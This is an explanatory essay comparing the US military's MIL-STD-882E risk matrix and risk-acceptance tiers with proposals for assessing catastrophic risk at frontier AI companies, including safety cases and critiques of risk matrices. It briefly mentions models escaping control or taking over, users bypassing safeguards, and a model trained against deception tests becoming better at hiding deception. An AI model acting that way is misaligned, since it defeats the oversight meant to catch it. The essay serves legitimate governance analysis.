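# Risk matrices and escalation tiers in proposals for governing frontier AI companies

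## The military standard and the companies it might be applied to

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a hazard a risk level based on judgments of how severe and how probable the harm is. An escalation tier is a rule that sends decisions about higher risks to more senior people or bodies. The US Department of Defense combines the two in MIL-STD-882E, its standard practice for system safety, issued in May 2012 and amended in September 2023. Engineers use the matrix to assign a risk level to each hazard in a weapon, vehicle or other system, then take any risk they cannot remove to an official whose rank depends on that level. A number of writers have recently proposed similar arrangements for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some propose matrices, and others propose sign-off rules, board committees or outside ratings. Few of these writers cite the military standard, so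 a resemblance to it is weak evidence that they borrowed from it.

Frontier AI companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The harms at issue are very large, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks like these. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to state in it the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. About a dozen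 companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. The commitments left each company to choose its own thresholds and methods, and AI had no settled practice to copy, so writers on AI governance looked to older industries. Aviation and nuclear power had long experience of reasoning about rare, disastrous failures, and banks had worked out who inside a firm may take a risk and who must check them.

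### Scoring a hazard

The Department of Defense's standard, *System Safety* (2012), defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident, or "mishap". Risk is the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. The program manager (the government official responsible for a system) and the contractor that builds it first write down how they will manage hazards. They then look for hazards, from first design to disposal, in the hardware, the software, the points where people operate the system and the conditions of its use, drawing on accident data and experience with older systems. They record every hazard in a hazard tracking system open to both government and contractor, along with its scores, the measures against it and, eventually, who accepted the risk.

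Each hazard next receives a severity category.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Environmental harm | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
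| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The military standard places a hazard in a severity category if it could cause any one of the outcomes listed for that category. The top category, Catastrophic, has no upper limit, so it includes both a brake failure that could kill one driver and an explosion that could kill thousands. Grouping these together loses little information about a truck's hazards, but it would lose a great deal about harms as large as those that writers on AI have in mind.

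The probability level comes from a second table. The last column below gives example figures from the standard's appendix, which are non-binding guidance for programs.

| Probability level | Over the life of one item | Across the fleet | Example figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Happens often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Happens several times | Happens frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
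| C Occasional | Likely at some time | Happens several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, yet reasonable to expect | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in 1 million |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

A figure of this kind can be interpreted only with a measure of exposure, such as the life of one item, a number of flight hours or missile firings, miles driven, or years of service. One failure in 10,000 miles and one in 10,000 vehicle lifetimes are very different risks. Programs must therefore document any numerical definitions they use. Under the standard, representative data on how often a failure occurs are preferable, but scorers may work from the verbal descriptions where there are none. The bands are uneven, and Remote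 alone covers a thousandfold range. Level F is for hazards that no longer exist, and a program cannot assign it on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment.

The two scores together make a code, such as 1D for a Catastrophic hazard with Remote probability, and the matrix gives each code a risk level.

| | A Frequent | B Probable | C Occasional | D Remote | E Improbable | F Eliminated |
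|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| 2 Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 3 Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 4 Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

All three Low cells are in the Negligible row, so a hazard that could kill someone is rated Medium or higher, however improbable it is, until a designer removes the hazard.

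A program may depart from these tables only with formal approval under the policy of its military department or agency, and any variant must be based on the originals. For example, the Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a local supplement for its test complex at Arnold in Tennessee, merges Medium and Low into a single Low level. A squadron commander or director may approve risks at that level.

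### Reducing the risk and accepting the rest

After recording the initial risk level, the contractor looks for ways to reduce it, which the standard ranks by effectiveness. The best option is a design or material that removes the hazard. If that is not feasible, engineers alter the design to make a mishap less severe or less likely. The next options are engineered features, such as an interlock that interrupts the chain of events, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on that last group alone. The goal is the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. The program then confirms, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, that each measure is in place and works.

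Before a program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a hazard, a named official must sign off on the risk that remains after mitigation. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation. This definition includes no figure below which a risk is automatically acceptable.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on the engineering of defense systems, names the officials:

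- For High risks, the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a military department or defense agency, or the defense acquisition executive, who does so for the whole department.
- For Serious risks, an official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a portfolio of programs.
- For Medium and Low risks, the program manager.

The officials who accept risk are all on the government's side of the contract. The firm that designed the system scores and reduces the risk but cannot accept it. The officials still have a stake in the program, however. According to the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), a program executive officer balances risk against cost, schedule and performance across the portfolio.

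A user representative represents the people who will face the hazard. For a system going into service, this is a command or agency that formally represents its users. For a test, it is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment at risk. The representative takes part throughout the system's life, ranks as a peer of the accepting official, and must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. It is less clear how binding this concurrence is. A briefing from NDIA, a defense industry association, describes it as a recommendation to the accepting official, which would make a refusal a strong objection but not a veto. Civilians outside the chain of command have no such representative, although the search for hazards must include effects on the public.

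The standard's 2012 text refers to DoDI 5000.02 for these authorities, but that reference is out of date. The department later split up the instruction and moved the systems engineering rules to 5000.88, according to a table in the 2022 revision of 5000.02. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* reproduces wording that refers more loosely to the "applicable" instructions in the 5000 series. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amendment of 27 September 2023 as the standard's current version. Instruction 5000.88 is still in force. *DoW Instructions*, the official list published under the department's new name, the Department of War, showed it on 5 September 2026 in its original November 2020 form, with no amendments. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has no later entry for it.

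One of the job titles in the rule has since changed. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 the conversion of program executive offices into portfolio acquisition executives, to whom program managers now answer directly. The Air Force has made the change across all 17 of its portfolios. The new executives presumably inherit the authority to accept Serious risks, though the instruction's text predates them. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives them power to move money and adjust system features to deliver on time and under budget, so the officials under pressure to meet the schedule would also be the ones who can accept the risks.

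According to the NDIA briefing, acceptance of a risk holds only for a given configuration and set of operating conditions. After a system enters service, the program office maintains the log and monitors accident reports, user feedback and changes to hardware, software or mission. A new hazard, or a known one whose risk turns out to be higher, needs a new acceptance at the appropriate level. Program reviews and fielding decisions must also address the status of every Serious and High risk. Local practice varies. The Arnold supplement calls for a review of Low risks every three years, and the Air Force's *AFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AFLCMCSUP* (2023) sets up a database in which higher-level safety staff can see the High and Serious risks that senior officials have accepted.

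### An invented case: braking software

Suppose the Army orders a truck with software-controlled brakes that have no direct mechanical link to the pedal. A fault that delays braking could cause a crash that kills the crew, so the hazard's severity is Catastrophic. Its probability is harder to determine. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from the record of similar valves, but according to the standard's section on software, they cannot do the same for a single software function. The section also bars programs from relying on severity and probability alone to assess software risk.

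The program must also classify the software by how much control it exercises. The standard has five control categories, from autonomous software, which acts with no possibility of safe intervention, down to software with no bearing on safety. A separate matrix combines the control category with severity to give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the program must do. At road speed the driver has no time to step in, so the braking software is in the first category and has an index of 1. The program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If it left part of this work undone, it would have to record the software's contribution to risk as High in the log. The program manager could then pay for the work or prepare a case for accepting a High risk.

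Suppose the analysis finds that a controller bought from a supplier can stall for two seconds when battery voltage drops, and nothing else in the truck would stop it. Under the example criteria in the standard's appendix, a defect that can lead directly to a catastrophic mishap is rated High. Conventional brakes would remove the hazard, but the program manager rules them out because the Army wants the truck to follow a convoy by itself. A warning light and extra driver training would be cheap, but they are the weakest measures for controlling a Catastrophic hazard. The contractor instead adds a hydraulic backup that engages when the controller stalls, and tests confirm it works.

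The backup moves the software into the second control category, but the index for a Catastrophic hazard is still 1, so the program must do the same analysis as before. Under the appendix's criteria, the software's contribution is Serious because there is one independent safeguard between the fault and a crash. The hazard as a whole, including hardware faults for which the contractor has test mileage, scores 1D, which is also Serious.

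The file goes to the program executive officer. The command whose soldiers will drive the truck has a representative of equal rank, who must concur before the officer signs. Soldiers do not drive the truck until then. If the Army had wanted test drivers in the truck before the backup was ready, the component acquisition executive would have had to separately accept the test's risk, rated High. In the first winter, several trucks brake late. The program office raises the probability to Occasional, which changes the rating from 1D to 1C and makes the risk High. The earlier signature no longer covers it, so the file goes to the component acquisition executive.

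### Seven elements to look for

The procedure breaks down into seven elements, any of which a proposal for AI companies might keep, alter or drop.

1. Severity categories, with written criteria for each grade of harm.
2. Probability levels, with any figures tied to a stated exposure such as miles or years.
3. A fixed matrix, which gives the same risk level to the same pair of scores unless someone with authority has approved a variant.
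4. Authority that rises with risk, so that a named and more senior official must accept a higher level.
5. Acceptance before anyone is exposed to the hazard, including in tests.
6. Formal concurrence by the users' representative, at a rank equal to the accepting official's, for Serious and High risks.
7. Tracking of every hazard, with re-acceptance when the risk changes.

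## Risk matrices drawn up for AI

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI looked for hazards in Codex, a language model trained to write computer code. The framework assessed risk by the probability and severity of each hazard, and also considered the distribution of harm where it could fall mainly on one group of people. Engineers understood the failure modes of such models poorly, so the analysis began with tests of what Codex could do. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables in a program, for instance, but struggled with four or more. Heidy Khlaaf, one of the two primary authors, later wrote that the framework adapted the military standard MIL-STD-882E and added severity categories for the harms of language models.

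### Khlaaf's version of the military matrix

Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security consultancy Trail of Bits, extended the approach from code to AI systems in general. She recommended MIL-STD-882E as a base for AI risk frameworks.

Khlaaf preferred the military standard to the methods others had borrowed. Some AI auditors had used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each part of a machine might fail. FMEA relies on measured failure rates for parts that break at random, but software fails because of design flaws, which remain until someone changes the design. Other writers had borrowed security scoring, but its scores are subjective, and security methods protect a system from its surroundings, while Khlaaf was concerned with harm from the system to the people around it. The military standard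 assesses the system as a whole, so it can also cover failures that no single part causes. She also rejected equating safety with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals. A system that does exactly what its makers intended can still hurt people, so someone must assess the harm separately.

Khlaaf credits her severity table to both the 2022 framework and the military standard. The table has four categories, as the standard does, but the wording differs.

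| Khlaaf's category | Kept from the standard | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental harm | The $10 million line | "Direct harm"; significant loss of systems or assets |
| 2 Critical | Reversible significant environmental harm | Permanent partial disability, three people in hospital, the dollar range | Incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm; serious errors affecting many people; a looser measure of asset loss |
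| 3 Major (Marginal in the standard) | Injury, reversible environmental harm | Occupational illness, the lost work day, the dollar range | Serious errors affecting a few people; moderate asset loss |
| 4 Minor (Negligible in the standard) | Injury, minimal environmental harm | Occupational illness, the lost work day, the $100,000 line | Errors with no long-term harm; negligible asset loss |

The additions cover harms that a truck cannot cause, such as a chatbot drawing a user into extremism, but they make the categories less precise. The military standard separates its categories by things an assessor can count, such as a day off work or three people in hospital. Khlaaf relies on words like "many" and "moderate", so two careful assessors could disagree about an error that affects forty people. "Direct harm" is the hardest phrase to apply, because taken literally it would make a bruise Catastrophic.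 A permanent partial disability is Critical under the standard, but under her table an assessor could call it direct harm and rate it Catastrophic, or call it an injury to a few people and rate it Major.

For probability, Khlaaf keeps the names of the standard's first five levels, from Frequent to Improbable, and drops the sixth, Eliminated. She does not define these levels for either a single item or a fleet, but she allows assessors to use numerical data or a guide that matches figures to the names. Estimating likelihood is outside the paper's scope. She explains that a machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot infer its failure rate from the design.

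Khlaaf's matrix, which she calls a Hazard Risk Index, crosses the four severity categories with the five probability levels. Its twenty cells contain codes from 1A to 4E but no risk levels. This omission matters because the codes alone do not rank the risks. In the military matrix, 2B is High and 1D is only Serious, although 1D has the worse severity. She says the index is based on the product of probability and severity, but she assigns no numbers to either. She intends teams to use the index to compare hazards and decide which to control first, and to recalculate it after each set of mitigations until no undesirable risk remains. She does not define undesirable risk or say who decides when a team may stop, and she leaves organization-wide risk management to others.

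Khlaaf gives a code to only one hazard, which concerns an image classifier for skin cancer. Its training data represent some groups poorly, and the trigger is its use on a patient with a non-white skin tone. The classifier may then miss a cancer or label it benign. Khlaaf scores this 2B, Critical and Probable. An assessor could also defend 1B, because a missed cancer can kill and both her table and the standard's put death in the Catastrophic category. Both codes are High in the military matrix, so either would go to the same official.

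Khlaaf's appendix also leaves out the part of the military standard that deals with software, including the control categories and the criticality index from the braking example. She does recommend the related practice of using more rigorous techniques as the required level of safety rises. But she adds that some of the main techniques, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), do not carry over to machine learning models.

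*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) comes closer to the military software matrix, though it is explicitly modeled on IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, which cover electronic systems in industry and in cars. Its framework is for engineers who use language models in their work, and it rates impact and autonomy. The impact scale starts at Low, for minimal or reversible consequences, and the autonomy scale reflects how far a person can step in and correct the model. Neither scale measures the probability of failure. A company that builds language models would have to apply the framework to uses it does not control.

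### Stating the conditions of use

Khlaaf criticized the 2022 framework for giving no clear way to assess a model with many different uses. She proposes defining an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle. In her view, the risks of general models have been intractable to evaluate because no one has defined these conditions for them.

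She describes a domain under five headings:

- the application, such as health or law;
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data trained the model;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability;
- assets, such as data, computing power and money.

For each intended use, assessors work through every heading and record the hazards that arise when the headings interact. Assessing each use separately partly makes up for the lack of a stated exposure, such as the miles or missile firings used in the military standard. The label Occasional means little for an error by a general chatbot but is much more informative for a skin cancer classifier in a hospital with a known mix of patients, provided that assessors also state a number of scans.

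The method suits a hospital that installs a model for one purpose better than a company that releases a model to millions of people. No domain that the developer of a general model would specify covers someone who asks for help with a weapon, and Khlaaf's baseline list of users doesn't include a person who intends harm. She encourages assessors to add categories, and she treats hostile acts as a type of hazard to analyze within the larger assessment. She also argues that it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first. But the developer of a general model has to decide whether to release it before most of its uses exist, and separate assessments of each intended use do not settle that decision.

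### Koessler and Schuett's changes

In the next proposal, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, searched other industries for techniques that companies building general models could apply to catastrophic risk. They had in mind OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and defined catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. They started with IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists techniques for assessing risk, and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which have a long tradition of risk assessment.

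The search produced more than 100 techniques, and Koessler and Schuett removed those that

- apply only to business risks;
- neglect rare but extreme events;
- aim to make people perform routine tasks reliably;
- were developed to test the reliability of hardware.

For the last exclusion, they cited Khlaaf's argument that AI systems are too complex for such methods. Among the remaining techniques, they favored those that can handle interactions between events, combine different people's views or clarify future developments. They preferred verbal scales to numerical ones because catastrophic risks from AI are hard to quantify, but they kept some numerical techniques.

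Three of the ten remaining techniques received the top grade of "strongly recommended": risk matrices; risk taxonomies, which sort risks into categories; and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts. Matrices do little to capture interactions between risks, since each risk has its own cell, but Koessler and Schuett chose them because they allow comparison. A company can place a catastrophe, a lawsuit and a theft of trade secrets in one table and show it to its leaders or auditors.

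A company that follows their account first writes a consequence scale and a likelihood scale, usually with three to five points each, and sets a period for the likelihood scale, such as the next year. It then assigns each cell a priority, perhaps from I to V, and may add decision rules, such as always treating a risk with the highest consequence and the highest likelihood. They cite IEC 31010 for this procedure, not the military standard, but they quote Khlaaf's definition of Catastrophic, which draws on the military wording. They list her matrix and one from Microsoft as existing examples for societal harms from AI, and suggest four changes to suit catastrophic risk.

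The simplest change is to add a new top category, "global", above catastrophic, major, moderate and minor. A single death is enough for the top category in both Khlaaf's matrix and the military standard's, so a company worried about millions of deaths needs another row. But Koessler and Schuett do not say where "global" begins, and it has no upper limit, so an epidemic that kills two million people could share a row with human extinction.

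They also suggest that companies give consequence more weight than likelihood when setting priorities. For example, a global risk with the third-highest likelihood could have the highest priority, while a major risk (third on the consequence scale) would have only the second-highest priority even at the highest likelihood. This reverses an example in IEC 31010 that favors likelihood. It matches the military matrix, which rates a Catastrophic hazard with Occasional probability as High and a Marginal hazard with Frequent probability as Serious. They seem to have arrived at the same pattern independently.

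Their third suggestion is to score the sources of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. Final outcomes are hard to rank because doing so requires ethical judgments. A trillion deaths are clearly worse than 100 million, but either is much harder to compare with lasting environmental damage or a society that can no longer tell truth from falsehood. Likelihood estimates for such outcomes may also be highly speculative, whereas some data exist on the sources. Instead of scoring "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen," a company could score the risk that users get past the safeguards trained into a model and the risk that they get past the limits on access to it. Instead of "takeover by misaligned AI," it could score the risks that particular dangerous abilities or tendencies emerge in a model.

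The last change replaces likelihood with vulnerability, a weakness that makes a system susceptible to harm. Koessler and Schuett call this an emerging approach to infrequent and highly uncertain risks. The scale can be as simple as high, medium and low. The score depends mainly on whether the company has controls that would prevent the harm or limit it afterwards, and on how well they work. Assessors can check this with bow tie analysis, which uses a diagram to link each cause and consequence of a risk to the controls on it. They can also consider whether the threat is internal or external, whether it is deliberate or negligent, and how quickly the harm would arrive. The company then weights these factors to produce a single score, but the paper gives no weights.

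The military standard's software matrix also leaves out probability, but it only determines how much analysis and testing a program must do. The Department of Defense states that this matrix, despite its appearance, is not an assessment of risk. Koessler and Schuett's vulnerability matrix, by contrast, produces a priority directly.

### Scoring one misuse risk by likelihood and by vulnerability

Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help a terrorist create a new pathogen and kill millions of people. The harm would fall into category 1 of Khlaaf's table, along with an accident that kills one person. On Koessler and Schuett's scale, it would be global, whichever second axis the company uses.

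To score likelihood, the company must first choose a period, such as the year after release, and then ask a panel of experts for forecasts. If the estimates ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, they would cover Remote, Occasional and Probable in the military standard's example bands. Koessler and Schuett's rule gives an Occasional global risk the highest priority, and presumably a Probable one too. They give no priority for Remote, but the military matrix rates a Catastrophic hazard one level lower when it is Remote than when it is Occasional. The experts' disagreement would therefore affect the result only if the company believed the lowest estimates, and it would have no record of similar attacks to help it decide whether to believe them.

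The company examines its safeguards to score its vulnerability. Testers get past the model's refusals in a day. Monitoring catches half of their attempts, and anyone with an email address can open an account. The company rates its vulnerability high and gives the risk top priority. It then adds identity checks and a second filter. A new team of testers fails to get through in three weeks, so the company lowers the rating to medium.

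The main advantage of the vulnerability score is that it depends on things the company can test and improve. But it leaves out how many people would try to cause harm. A company with good safeguards and a thousand determined attackers may face more risk than one with poor safeguards and no attackers. Testers may also fail to get past safeguards that a better-funded group could defeat. Because the company rates its own safeguards, it could rate them generously to lower the priority of a global harm. Koessler and Schuett do not give a priority for global risks with medium or low vulnerability, so nothing in their proposal prevents this.

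Scoring the source is difficult for a different reason. If testers can get past the refusals in a day, users will probably do so often, so the likelihood is easy to rate. The consequence is harder to rate because most people who get past a refusal do not want a pathogen. If the company gives every bypass the consequence of the worst one, it rates even harmless bypasses as global risks. If it uses the typical consequence, the risk looks minor and the score does not reflect the rare terrorist. The company would have to describe the source more narrowly, as a bypass by someone with the skill and intent to use what the model provides, which would require another uncertain estimate.

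### The limits that Koessler and Schuett admit

Koessler and Schuett warn that the priorities in a matrix always involve value judgments, and that the consequence scale sometimes does. There is no single correct answer to how many deaths equal a given financial loss.

Koessler and Schuett also warn that scores depend on how finely a company divides its risks. On the military matrix, a Catastrophic hazard with a probability of 1 in 200 is Occasional, so its risk is High. If an assessor divides it into ten separate causes, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, each is rated Remote and its risk is only Serious. The total danger is about the same, but the file would go to a less senior official. They ask companies to keep the level of detail as consistent as possible, which would limit this effect but not establish which level is correct.

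Their third warning is that the categories only rank risks. Two risks in the lowest priority class do not add up to one in the class above, so a company cannot use a matrix to calculate its total risk. Other writers have raised mathematical objections to the method as a whole.

The largest gap is that Koessler and Schuett do not say how much risk is acceptable. They assume that a company has already decided this, and they leave the method for deciding to further research. The military standard does not give a number either, but it leaves the decision to officials designated in a separate Department of Defense instruction. Koessler and Schuett only ask companies to set up structures that ensure assessment results affect decisions, and they note that assessing risk may be easier and cheaper than acting on the results. They are more specific about timing and recommend assessments before training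 as well as before release. In a survey they cite of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98 percent agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94 percent that they should do so before training. Assessment at these points would give someone a chance to refuse the risk before anyone is exposed to it, as in the military procedure.

### Judging a safety case with a matrix

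A matrix can also help an outside body decide whether a company's argument for safety is good enough. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and that evaluators such as a regulator or an industry committee assess it. As in military practice, the firm that scores a risk is then separate from the authority that accepts it. Khlaaf's paper and Koessler and Schuett's do not require this separation.

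To build the case, the developer describes the AI systems, the people and software around them, and the setting. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). It justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the whole into subsystems and argues that none of them is likely to cause a listed outcome alone. Finally, it considers what the subsystems could do together. The developer may also put a probability on each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate. Clymer and colleagues modeled these steps on traditional methods such as FMEA, the parts-based analysis that Khlaaf considers unsuitable for AI. The final step partly addresses her objection because it covers failures that no subsystem would cause by itself.

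Clymer and colleagues print a matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. It has five levels of severity, lettered A to E, and five levels of probability, numbered 5 to 1, so a frequent and catastrophic risk is 5A. Red cells mark unacceptably high risks. Clymer and colleagues argue that evaluators could judge safety cases in the same way, accepting only lower probabilities for worse outcomes. They suggest that the severity of AI risks might run from 10 to 100 deaths up to "total human disempowerment". Even the bottom of that range is within the military standard's Catastrophic category, so the scale would separate harms that the military matrix groups together. They do not draw a matrix for AI or define the severity levels between the two ends of the range.

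They do give one example of a threshold, a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe during a deployment window, the period for which evaluators have approved the system. They describe a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In the military standard's example figures, 0.1 percent is the boundary between Occasional and Remote, where the risk level of a Catastrophic hazard changes from High to Serious. But the military figure can refer to the life of one item, while a deployment window could last a few months. Ten successive windows at 0.1 percent each would add up to about 1 percent, so evaluators would need to limit the total risk over time as well as the risk in each window.

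Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that a developer could use to show that an outcome is unlikely:

- the systems are not capable of causing it;
- control measures would stop them;
- the systems can be trusted not to cause it;
- credible AI advisers judge the systems safe.

The argument from control measures resembles Koessler and Schuett's vulnerability score. The developer assumes that some users and models will pursue the most effective harmful strategy available to them, and tries to show that the controls would still work. The developer therefore doesn't need to estimate how many people would try, but the strength of the argument depends on how well the developer has searched for such strategies.

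Because a developer can leave inconvenient possibilities out of its own case, Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case". The idea came from Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft and concluded that safety cases should direct attention to possible failures. Evaluators would read both cases, preferably after several rounds of argument, and then decide. The outside experts would be somewhat like the military user representative, except that they would not represent the people at risk and their agreement would not be required. Auditors would monitor the system after release and withdraw its certification if new evidence undermined the safety case. Approval would also expire at the end of the deployment window, even if nothing had gone wrong, unless the developer got a new assessment to extend it.

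## Estimating likelihood without a record of failures

Khlaaf left estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper, and Koessler and Schuett suggested that companies could score their own vulnerability instead. They all had good reason to avoid the question, because a company can describe a catastrophe in advance but has very little evidence of how probable it is.

### Why counting failures does not work

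Engineers can score a valve's likelihood of failure from the record of similar valves, as in the braking example, but nobody has a record of epidemics started with a language model's help. Data on smaller events, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards, do not show how often a bypass would end in catastrophe.

Software faults come from the design, not from random wear, as Khlaaf pointed out, so a long run without failures is reassuring only if future conditions resemble past ones. Suppose a company runs a million test prompts and sees no dangerous answers. If the prompts are a random sample of real use, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 3 in a million. At a billion prompts a month, that still allows up to 3,000 dangerous answers a month. This bound does not apply if real prompts differ from the tested ones.

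An estimate of the likelihood of misuse made before a model is released can soon be out of date, because that likelihood depends on the attackers' skill and on what other companies release. Someone who wants help with a weapon tries new wordings, learns from others what worked, and switches to another model if the first is too well guarded.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An advanced system might also find ways to fail that its designers never considered.

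Tests can also lose their value as evidence, as a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer argues in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series for individual authors' views. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tire on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the trunk. A test that tempts a model to deceive its developers can make a hidden failure evident. If the developers then train the model to pass such tests, it may become more honest or just better at hiding deception, and later tests of the same kind may not show which.

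### Cox's case against risk matrices

Even with good estimates of likelihood, a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of matrices in general, comparing their ratings with a quantitative measure of risk, typically probability multiplied by severity. It lists MIL-STD-882C, an earlier version of the military standard, among the documents that had encouraged organizations to adopt matrices.

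Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. They can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, which he calls range compression, and they can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because rating uncertain consequences requires subjective judgment. He concluded that effective spending on safety measures cannot be based on a matrix's categories. He also noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

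Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why no choice of ratings can remove these errors completely. On a graph of probability against severity, risks of equal size lie on a curve. A 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 are on the same curve, because the expected loss is $100 in both cases. The curve slopes downward, while the edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve has to cut through cells. Every cell it cuts contains both larger and smaller risks than the curve represents.

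Cox requires, at minimum, that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The military matrix meets this requirement, at least for monetary losses and with the example probabilities in the standard's appendix. The smallest High risks, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million and a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 million, each have an expected loss of $10,000, while every Low risk has an expected loss under $1,000. The major errors involve the two levels in between, particularly in the Catastrophic row, which has no upper limit on losses.

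*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox's work that uses the older military matrix. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent. An assessor would probably rate each one-ounce spill Negligible, which makes the first leak a Medium risk, while the second would be High. Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. An assessor who treated a week's leakage as a single hazard would avoid the error, so the result depends partly on how the assessor defines the event.

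### A reversal in the current military matrix

Errors can be larger when the harms are larger. Suppose a program uses the example probability bands in *MIL-STD-882E* and has three hazards, with all probabilities stated for the same exposure.

| Hazard | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Code and risk level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 1C, High | Component or defense acquisition executive |
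| B | 5 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1D, Serious | Program executive officer |
| C | 5 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.5 | 1E, Medium | Program manager |

All three hazards are Catastrophic. From A to C, the expected number of deaths rises a hundredfold while the risk level falls. Under the Department of Defense's rules, the users' representative must also concur for hazards A and B but not C.

The matrix orders every pair in the table wrongly, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right on average. This illustrates why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated. A frontier AI company's risks probably follow this pattern, because its models often give mildly harmful answers, while the disasters that most worry people are rare.

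Expected deaths are only one reasonable measure of risk. The ranking looks even worse to someone who gives extra weight to a disaster that kills a million people at once. Someone who distrusts an estimate as small as 5 in 10 million might defend the ranking, arguing that senior officials should spend their time on risks that engineers can measure. But if hazard C were ten times more likely than estimated, it would be a Serious risk, and the program manager would have accepted it without the authority to do so.

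### What the defenders reply

Some practitioners think that critics of matrices overlook how people use them. According to Julian Talbot (2018), matrices prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating, bring some consistency to priorities and keep a risk workshop on track. He accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda can produce misleading ratings with them. In another article, he compares studies like Cox's to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which may be correct but doesn't show how people take the drug. He thinks that studying a poorly defined matrix in isolation from its inputs has the same weakness.

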